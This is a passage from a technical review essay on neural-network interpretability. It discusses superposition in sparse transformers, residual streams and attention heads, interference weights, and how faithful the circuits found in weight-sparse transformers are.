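TopK did best, but about 35% of its neurons never fired on the validation data. The essay doesn't explain how the average treats these dead neurons. If the researcher counted them as having zero entropy, they alone could account for the 30% drop. Judging neurons by hand gives some independent support, though the difference between 9 of 20 and 5 of 20 could easily be chance.

The researcher then trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models. Those trained on the TopK model needed fewer active features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The essay suggests that the features may still be entangled even though few neurons fire. That is possible, but the poor reconstruction could also come from the autoencoder itself. The Sparse Transformer's MLP outputs are exact sums of at most eight known vectors, and an autoencoder with the right size and sparsity still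 recovered those vectors poorly. It is also unclear whether the essay's autoencoders were trained on the MLP neurons or the residual stream, and only the latter would bear on displacement into the stream.

These results are exploratory, with one training run per setting. The baseline perplexity of 19.8 is surprisingly high for such simple text. The Sparse Transformer's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.3. Different tokenisers make the two numbers hard to compare, but the essay's models may not have finished learning. I would put some weight on the orthogonality result, because simple algebra predicts it, but little on the exact ranking.

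### Against the 2023 verdict

Although the Sparse Transformer trains on cross-entropy, its neurons are far easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss. Bricken and colleagues argued against sparse architectures. If they meant that sparsity cannot make neurons much more interpretable without hurting prediction, they seem to be wrong, at least when the designer can add more neurons.

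The narrower claim that architecture alone cannot produce *fully* monosemantic language models still stands. A score of 0.866 means GPT-4o-mini classified about 17 of 20 examples correctly. Some of the errors may come from poor descriptions, but the score is also consistent with many neurons being mixed, particularly at weak activations.

The training text also makes the task easier, because the Sparse Transformer has about 41,000 MLP neurons for stories with a small vocabulary and simple plots. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world are beyond a model of this size. If mixing depends on the number of features per neuron, the same architecture trained on ordinary web text should have neurons that mix noticeably more features, and it might need a much wider layer to separate them again. Nobody has yet trained a Sparse Transformer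 on such text to find out how much wider the layer would have to be.

Even at this scale, the model is useful for research. Korznikov and colleagues have used it to compare two interpretability methods against a known answer. Transcoders recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. Transcoders also did better at other sparsity levels and with two other kinds of gate.

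## Mixed features in the residual stream and in attention heads

If limiting the Sparse Transformer's MLP neurons displaces features, they could end up in the residual stream or the attention heads. Ordinary transformers also mix features in both places, so the question is whether the limit makes the mixing worse.

### 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions

Of the 8,192 output vectors in a layer of the Sparse Transformer, at most 256 can be perpendicular to each other, because the stream has only 256 dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a classical lower limit on the overlap, the Welch–Rankin bound. For $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest cosine between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

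$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}},$$

which is 0.0615 here. The typical cosine (the root mean square over all pairs) can't be lower than this either. Random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/16, or 0.0625, so training can hardly reduce the average overlap below the random level.

But training can affect which neurons overlap. It can make the outputs of neurons that often fire together nearly perpendicular, while letting those of neurons that never fire together overlap heavily with little harm. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a small network with two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. Overlaps between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large.

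Suppose eight neurons with random output directions fire at strength 1, and a later layer reads a neuron's strength by projecting the stream onto its output vector. For an active neuron, the reading is 1 plus seven cosines, each about 1/16 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically about $\sqrt{7}/16 \approx 0.17$ in size.

That is small enough to tell whether one particular neuron fired. But the layer has 8,184 silent neurons, and about 19 of them would read above 0.5 by chance. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut false readings to about 0.3 per token, but about as many active neurons would then read below the threshold.

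These figures cover one layer's output, but other components write to the stream too. By the end of the fifth layer, up to 40 neurons have written to it, which raises the noise to about $\sqrt{39}/16 \approx 0.39$ if they all fire equally strongly. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that attention outputs are low-rank, meaning they mostly occupy only some of the available dimensions, so they may overlap more than random directions would. However, a later layer doesn't need to recover every neuron, and it can learn a better readout than simple projection.

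### What widening the MLP changes

The table below shows the same calculation for four of the widths that Korznikov and colleagues trained. The last column assumes random output directions and eight active neurons.

| Neurons per layer | Lowest possible typical cosine | Silent neurons that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.054 | about 2 |
| 8,192 | 0.0615 | about 19 |
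| 16,384 | 0.062 | about 38 |

Once there are several neurons per dimension, adding more barely changes the cosines between their directions. The noise in any one reading depends on the number of active neurons, not the total number. But a wider layer has more directions to tell apart, so false readings become more common.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result for features that are either present or absent. If the feature directions are spread out evenly enough, a ReLU readout can, with high probability, identify exactly which features are present, as long as the expected number present is at most of order $d/\log n$. Increasing $n$ from 1,024 to 8,192 directions lowers this limit by about 23%.

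Widening a sparse MLP could therefore increase crowding in the residual stream. If the extra 7,168 neurons represent distinctions that the narrower model doesn't make, the same 256 dimensions have to carry more features. This is an inference from geometry, and there are no known measurements of it.

Whether superposition has been displaced also depends on what the narrower model represents. In the distillation experiment, a dense layer of 1,024 mixed neurons reproduced about 92% of the variation in the output of 8,192 clean ones. The stream receives nearly the same vectors in both cases, so it is about equally crowded. If the loss-matched dense model represents most of the sparse model's features in its mixed neurons, the superposition in the sparse model's stream would have been there anyway and was not displaced. The sparse model's stream could even be easier to read, if TopK reduces the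 number of features active at once.

### A neuron that is ambiguous without the stream

The closest thing to evidence that the residual stream can take on superposition displaced from neurons is a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In it, Brian Chen, who ran the one-hot experiments, and Chris Olah describe one-layer transformers trained with a penalty that made neurons fire rarely. One neuron responded mainly to three unrelated kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and phrases such as "many of" and "some of". No other neuron fired to show which of the three was present, yet the model made sensible predictions for each by combining the neuron with the residual stream.

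For example, suppose the neuron adds 8 to the scores of three possible next tokens, the rest of the stream adds 4 to the score of the correct one, and 1,000 other tokens score 0. With the neuron alone, the correct token gets a probability of about 30%, the same as each of the two wrong candidates. With the rest of the stream alone, it gets about 5%. With both, it gets about 96%.

Chen and Olah call this superposition between the neurons and the stream. It may not be displacement, because the stream contains the current token's embedding with or without the penalty, and the penalty may have changed only how much the neuron relies on that embedding. They report no model trained without the penalty, so we can't tell whether displacement occurred. In either case, someone who inspects only the neurons will miss half of the code. Chen and Olah would rather have superposition inside the MLP layer,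 and they think methods that replace it with superposition between the neurons and the stream are counterproductive.

They also trained a model in which the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. This severely hurt performance, and the neurons were still polysemantic even when only one fired at a time. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words such as "was" and "had", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where it predicted "acy". The model could distinguish the two cases by how strongly the neuron fired, without using the residual stream.

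### Virtual weights and interference weights

Even if every neuron is monosemantic, the connections between neurons can be mixed. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. If neuron $i$ writes the vector $v_i$ and neuron $j$ in a later layer reads the stream with the vector $k_j$, the virtual weight between them is $k_j \cdot v_i$, ignoring normalisation.

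Two layers of the Sparse Transformer have about 67 million virtual weights between them, one for each pair of neurons. Two matrices with about 4.2 million entries in total determine them. For the loss-matched dense model, the numbers are about 1 million and 0.5 million. Making the layers eight times as wide multiplies the virtual weights by 64 but the parameters by only eight. Training can't set so many virtual weights independently, so some of them will be side effects of others.

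In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic call these side effects interference weights and define them as connections through the stream that either have no effect on the model's behaviour or make it worse. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, the network only has to copy each feature to its own output, so the virtual weights of −1/2 between different features are interference weights.

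Olah and colleagues compared the virtual weights in two toy networks of this kind, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, that differed only in their random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not remove the interference.

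To study this in a real language model, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. The model has no normalisation, so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. Because the MLP neurons were polysemantic, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace them. They calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token scores. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights and, going by the stated sizes, more than four fifths of these run through the attention heads.

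One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path from the input token to the output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight persists because its effect is tiny, as other paths lower the score of "utions" so far that it stays very unlikely anyway.

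The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues instead measured a weight's effectiveness, which estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. Effectiveness is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)]$, where $a$ is the vector of the weight's contributions to the next-token scores and the variance is taken over the predicted probabilities $p$. The effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest continuations of "IN", and "E" ranks second, after "T".

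Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, which the paper's introduction rounds to 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights, or 17 times the model's parameter count. When the team kept only 1%, close to the original parameter count, the model predicted much worse. They suspect that a better choice of units would allow a sparser description.

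The study shows that clean units can still be connected through a mixed channel. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is particularly clear evidence because both ends are single tokens, with no imperfect feature extraction involved. The model was not designed to be monosemantic, and the study doesn't test whether a constraint moved superposition elsewhere.

The Sparse Transformer probably has interference weights as well, since its neurons communicate through a stream of the same width. A neuron for hunger could have a large virtual weight to a neuron for loud noises without ever affecting it in practice. TopK may make such weights less harmful, because interference has no effect on a silent neuron unless it lifts that neuron into the top eight. The weights could still mislead a researcher who reads them, and interference that is harmless on ordinary text might matter on unusual inputs. Olah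 and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

### How one attention head can do several jobs

An attention head has two parts. The query–key circuit determines which earlier tokens to attend to, and the value–output circuit determines what information to copy from them. If $x_t$ is the stream at the current token and $x_s$ the stream at an earlier one, the attention score is

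$$\frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in the head. A softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ts}$ that add up to one, and the head adds $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O W_V x_s$ to the stream.

Both circuits can handle more than one feature. If we write $x_t$ and $x_s$ as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. The head can therefore attend when any one of many unrelated pairs matches. The matrix $W_O W_V$ has rank up to $d_{\text{head}}$, so the head can also copy dozens of independent features at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through such pairs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split a head's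 query–key space into a few interpretable subspaces and find that high scores occur when features align within them.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated jobs. It connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also connects pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and attends from one line break to an earlier one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs, so the jobs seem to be distinct behaviours.

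Luger and colleagues tentatively conclude that another head in the same model does one general job, although it first looked mixed. It had appeared to select the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but it was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, it attended to the relevant content and copied it. The features that mark content as relevant are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Overlapping directions inside a head can thus reflect a useful generalisation, so measuring overlap alone would overstate the mixing.

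### How one feature can spread over several heads

Several heads can also share a single job. Attention superposition occurs when a layer performs more distinct attention operations than it has heads, by spreading operations over heads that also do other things. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a toy model of this. They generated five operations, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and value–output matrix $V_i$, and trained a model to reproduce their joint effect with two heads. Each head uses a weighted mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five matrices. If $M$ is the 2-by-5 matrix of mixing weights and $X$ holds the input vectors as rows, the two heads together produce

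$$\sum_{i,j} (M^\top M)_{ij}\, A_i X V_j$$

before a final ReLU. The terms with $i = j$ are the intended operations. All the others are interference, in which one operation's content moves along another's attention pattern.

$M^\top M$ is the same kind of matrix as in the toy models of feature superposition, and the five operations had a very similar geometry. This tended to happen only when the value–output matrices were sparse, probably because a sparse matrix affects few output coordinates, so the unwanted terms rarely fall on the same coordinates as the wanted ones. The sparse matrices belong to the operations that the model has to imitate, so the result doesn't show that forcing a head's own weights to be sparse, as in weight-sparse transformers, would cause attention superposition.

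In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the same effect in an 18-layer language model. They trained wide, sparse networks to imitate its attention layers. In one version, each learned feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads, while in the other, each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features were harder to interpret. We should expect the multi-head version to have some advantage because it can always copy the single-head version, but the advantage here is large.

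Features may also spread across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. This evidence is weaker because both layers read from the same residual stream, so they may pick up many of the same features, which a joint SAE would need to represent only once.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small units that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced 12 heads, and 64 could be active at each token. The units were about as interpretable as SAE features. One detects repeated phrases that continue with "you", and its computation is split almost equally between two of the original heads. About a quarter of the units were spread over several heads,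 so most operations seem to belong mainly to one head.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) found more spreading across attention heads in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every query and key piece spanned more than one head. One query piece was active on nearly every token, and removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended to them strongly.

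These heads attend to tokens by the same rule but seem to read different information from them. A single head can read only a small part of the stream, so the model may use several just to move more information, which doesn't require superposition. This spreading could also explain part of the difference between the two studies, because He and colleagues' method might count the same arrangement as several units, one per head.

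No current decomposition is complete. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights of attention heads that together track repeated names in a sentence. In one head, components that fire mainly on "John" account for most of the attention to the repeated name, and removing them largely suppresses that attention. But the method found no corresponding component for "Mary".

### Training attention to be sparse

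Researchers can also constrain attention directly. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models so that their heads make far fewer connections between tokens. Every possible connection has a switch, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and key. Training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the prediction loss below a target:

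$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau.$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open connections in layer $l$. The target loss $\tau$ was 3.50 for the smallest GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo 0.44%. On most tokens, a typical GPT-2 head now copied nothing.

Circuits also became smaller. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version. Across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

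This method limits how often heads move information, but not how many features they move at once. The surviving connections could carry more features each, or the MLPs could take over some of the computation, so sparse attention could itself cause displacement. Draye and colleagues measured circuit sizes, which don't show how much features overlap. Their models would be useful for studying displacement, because each sparse model predicts nearly as well as its original. Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a pretrained language model as a practical drawback of the approach.

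### Could MLP features move into attention?

We found no study that compares attention heads in models with and without a constraint on the MLP, so displacement of superposition from MLP neurons into attention heads is a conjecture. Research on attention superposition in ordinary models shows that heads can hold mixed features, but not that constraining the MLP adds to them.

Work displaced from a constrained MLP could plausibly move into attention heads, which already do some of what is usually left to MLPs. When Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues imitated attention outputs alone, some of the learned features attended only to the current token, so they moved nothing between positions. A head can also link words directly, for example by attending to "hair" and raising the score of "mirror". If TopK left no neuron free for that association, training could strengthen such a head instead.

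Attention heads can't take over everything that neurons do. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a linear function of what it reads. It can pass on "hungry" and "looking for something", but it would need the softmax or a later layer to respond only when both occur together. Simple associations between words would therefore be easier to displace into attention than features that depend on several conditions at once.

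## Weight-sparse transformers and their pruned circuits

When only the MLP neurons are constrained, the residual stream and attention heads can still represent mixed features. Constraining the weights of the whole network leaves much less room for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This sparsity constraint applies to the attention heads, MLPs, biases and token embeddings.

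In an ordinary transformer, a feature can be spread over many neurons with little penalty, because every later component can read all of them. A neuron in a weight-sparse model reads from only a few residual channels (individual coordinates of the residual stream) and writes to only a few, so most later neurons would pick up only a small part of a feature spread over hundreds of channels. Weight sparsity therefore creates pressure to keep each feature in a few channels and neurons.

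### How training keeps most weights at zero

Each training step begins with an ordinary update by the AdamW optimiser. The procedure then keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. If only two weights can be nonzero, the entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a single update makes its weight large enough to be kept. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and gradually lower the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training.

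They also limit activations, allowing up to a quarter to be nonzero wherever a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, or computes neurons, queries, keys or values. This limit is far looser than the one Korznikov and colleagues use in the Sparse Transformer. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

Most of the models have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and attention heads with only 16 dimensions. The full training set is 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by GPT-4 models.

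The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because current processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions, while a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026.

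### Where features could still mix

The limits differ from one part of the model to another.

| Part | Limit | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | few weights in and out, 1 in 4 active | several features in one neuron |
| Attention heads | few weights, 1 in 4 query, key and value entries nonzero | attending to any number of tokens |
| Residual stream | only on what components read and write | any number of channels nonzero at once |
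| Normalisation | none on the scale | every channel affects the others through the scale |
| Bigram table | none | any link between the current token and the next |

Gao and colleagues note that they don't directly make the residual stream sparse. Each component can write to at most a quarter of the channels at a given token, but different components can write to different channels, so the stream as a whole may still be dense.

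Even so, one can't freely rotate this stream like an ordinary one, because rotation would make the sparse matrices dense, which the training procedure doesn't allow. The channels therefore form a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask whether a single channel is monosemantic.

Sparse weights also remove most of the unintended connections through the stream. Suppose one neuron writes to ten of the 2,048 channels, and a neuron in a later layer reads from ten. If the channels are chosen at random, the two neurons have about a 5% chance of sharing at least one, so about 95% of the virtual weights between such neurons are exactly zero. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because some channels are used more than others. In the Sparse Transformer, almost none of the corresponding virtual weights are exactly zero.

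One of the method's developers argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. But this holds only if we treat the neurons and residual channels as the features. Suppose a channel carries both "inside a list" and "after an import statement", and a neuron that closes brackets reads it. The single nonzero weight between them then creates two connections between features, and the one from "after an import statement" is interference.

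Many neurons can write to the same channel, so a channel could easily mix features like this. If each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, as in GPT-2, and each neuron writes to ten channels, then each channel receives output from about 40 neurons per layer. Those neurons may all contribute to one feature, or to several.

Sparser weights also made the stream's activations sparser, although nothing forced them to be. Gao and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which is high when a channel is usually near zero and occasionally large. The increase is only weak evidence against displacement into the stream, because it could mean that features line up better with the channels rather than that they overlap less. When the axes are arbitrary, each channel contains a bit of many features and has low kurtosis, even if the features don't overlap at all.

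The models use RMSNorm because it keeps inactive channels at zero, whereas LayerNorm's centring can make them nonzero. For example, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 1 from (4, 0, 0, 0), giving (3, −1, −1, −1) before rescaling, while RMSNorm gives (2, 0, 0, 0). RMSNorm still divides every channel by a number that depends on all of them, and no individual weight represents this interaction.

The one dense component is the bigram table, which adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to encode which tokens usually follow which. The table holds some of the model's knowledge, but it is poorly suited to storing mixed features because each entry concerns one pair of tokens and the table has no access to anything earlier in the text.

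### Pruning a model down to a circuit

To find out how the models perform particular tasks, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests in which a model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single query, key or value coordinate in an attention head, or a single residual channel at a point where a component reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

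The search leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node. The node stays in the circuit if $\tau_i$ is positive. Otherwise, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\tau) + \lambda \cdot \#\{i : \tau_i > 0\},$$

where the second term penalises the number of nodes kept. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses the gradient of a smooth sigmoid in its place. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, whereas an even guess between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

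Finally, the procedure rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores to reduce the loss. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

### How much smaller the circuits are

At any given task loss, the weight-sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. Since the two models have similar pretraining losses, the sparse model's circuits can't be smaller merely because it is a worse model.

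Counting edges favours the sparse model, though. Ten nodes that feed another ten have 100 edges between them in a dense model and perhaps a dozen in a sparse one, even if the two circuits do the same thing. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and extracted a circuit for each of 100 kinds of object. The circuits had about three times fewer weights than the original model's after 70% removal and nine times fewer after 90%, but they contained slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9% of the total, compared with 15.0%).

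OpenAI's result is probably not just an effect of this kind. Zhang's models became sparse only after ordinary training, and Zhang suspects that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around that sparsity. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's on two of three tasks. On the third, two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, by a narrower margin. Drori's models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights, so this is a rough check.

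Gao and colleagues also tested completeness by ablating only the circuit, which severely harmed the model's performance on the task. This result makes it less likely that a large second pathway was doing the same work. In the Sparse Transformer's "mirror" example, by contrast, removing the proposed circuit made little difference.

### Reading the circuits

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day trying to understand each of three circuits. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One early MLP neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

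A more complicated circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head detects a nested list when that average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80.

Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model does make this mistake, closing a long nested list with a single bracket. They could also induce the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability make the long-list mistake too. I find these predictions more convincing than the circuit's low loss, because they concern the original model's behaviour on inputs that were not used in the pruning.

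These three circuits are a small part of what the models do, and the team chose them partly because they looked simple. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### Mixing inside the sparse model

Gao and colleagues found that some but not all nodes are exactly monosemantic over the whole training distribution. One channel in the string circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and described randomly chosen nodes as only somewhat interpretable.

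Even this channel can be described either as one feature with three values or as two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The second description makes it a case of superposition, the opposed pair that Shi and colleagues analyse. The distinction makes no practical difference here because a string can't have both kinds of quotation mark around it, so the two features never interfere.

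Connections outside the circuit are a better reason to suspect mixing. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges. The edges outside each circuit might support the same functions in other contexts, or might support quite different functions.

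In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of nodes may be useful to a model, or that much wider models would eliminate it. On this description, the superposition is left over rather than displaced, because dense models have more of it. But the comparison is a judgement from inspecting circuits, not a measurement of feature overlap.

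Some of the mixing might come from the training procedure. To prevent dead neurons, it keeps at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel when it enforces the weight limit. Gao and colleagues think this may preserve neurons that the model doesn't need, making random nodes look less monosemantic.

Simplifying a circuit by hand can also conceal mixing. In the bracket circuit, attention heads in two successive layers write to the same channel, and their outputs are highly correlated. Gao and colleagues removed the second contribution and scaled up the first to compensate. They warn that such rescaling "can hide superposition", since the second layer might also be writing something else. To check, they replaced the second contribution with a linear function of the first throughout the training distribution. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 when they deleted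 the contribution, so they concluded that superposition across the two layers was unlikely. The replacement leaves about a sixth of the contribution's effect on the loss unexplained, so the second layer may do a little more than amplify the first.

A sparse model can also encode information in the strength of an activation. Gao and colleagues tested this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, one for activations below a threshold and one for those above it. Many circuits still worked. But among models of the same total size, this restriction generally did more harm to those with sparser weights, even though their circuits were smaller.

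This is the one result in the paper that looks something like displacement. With fewer connections available, a model may use the strength of each signal to carry more information. However, the results were very noisy, and a node can carry information in its strength without representing unrelated things. For example, the bracket circuit's depth channel has one clear meaning, and its strength distinguishes text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list. It would be worrying to find a node like the one in Chen and Olah's experiment, where weak activations meant pronouns and strong ones meant "diplomacy". Telling these cases apart would require checking whether different strengths of the same node correspond to related things.

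### Describing single weights

Circuits show what a node does in one task. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked instead whether individual weights have a consistent role across all the text a model sees. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters.

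A good rule should fire where the weight is needed and nowhere else. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule fires. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it there undoes at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only where the rule does *not* fire undoes at most 25%. The rule must also fire on no more than half of the tokens. One weight in OpenAI's model matters at the words "import" and "from", and restoring it there undid all of the damage. A random rule that fires on 30% of tokens would undo only about 30% of the damage.

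The share of interpretable weights depends heavily on how strict the test is. In an earlier version of their paper, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reported that 17–35% of nonzero weights were interpretable in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. In a July 2026 version, they required scores to hold up on repeated samples of new text. About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense models. All the rates fell, but those of the dense models fell by a much larger proportion, which suggests that many of their apparent successes were luck.

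The comparison has no proper loss-matched control. One of the dense models, Pythia-70M, was trained on much more varied text than the sparse models. The other, a small model trained on the same stories as Drori's sparse model, is the fairer comparison.

The rules left the other 85% of weights in OpenAI's model unexplained, but this doesn't show that those weights are mixed. The rules are short pieces of Python code that inspect nearby tokens, so they can't easily express something like "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that could inspect only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that could also look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83 for the same weight, a clear pass. Many of the other unexplained weights have such small effects that numerical noise may swamp them.

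Passing the test also doesn't show that a weight is monosemantic. The most common rules check for particular tokens, and one type checks whether the token is "th", "ode" or "b". A weight that matters at exactly these tokens could pass easily, even if the three are unrelated. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

A neuron can also do more than its label suggests. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, but others respond to "thought" and "believed" and push its activation in the opposite direction, and several respond to commas and full stops. These could all be parts of one computation that separates speech from similar verbs, so the variety doesn't prove that the neuron mixes separate features.

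### When pruning finds a circuit that the model doesn't use

The more serious objection to weight-sparse circuits is that they may not be faithful to the model. The pruning procedure rewards a circuit for being small and getting the right answer, but not for computing it the way the model does. Drori found several cases in which a circuit got the right answer in a different way from the model.

The most striking example is a nonsense task. In the original task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" depending on the name. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. No sensible model of English would do this, yet pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes where the original task needed about ten.

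This is possible because there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000. Removing a node also changes what later nodes receive, so the search can find combinations in which the unwanted contributions happen to cancel. Earlier studies had found masks that perform well on image tasks in networks with random weights. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit needed three times as many nodes as the real one, but a circuit of 30 nodes would ordinarily count as small.

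Circuits for sensible tasks had problems as well. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit contained no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes that supplied the head's information were active almost only on names, but it missed the step in which the model finds the name. A necessity test might not reveal this, since deleting the nodes active on names would probably harm the full model too.

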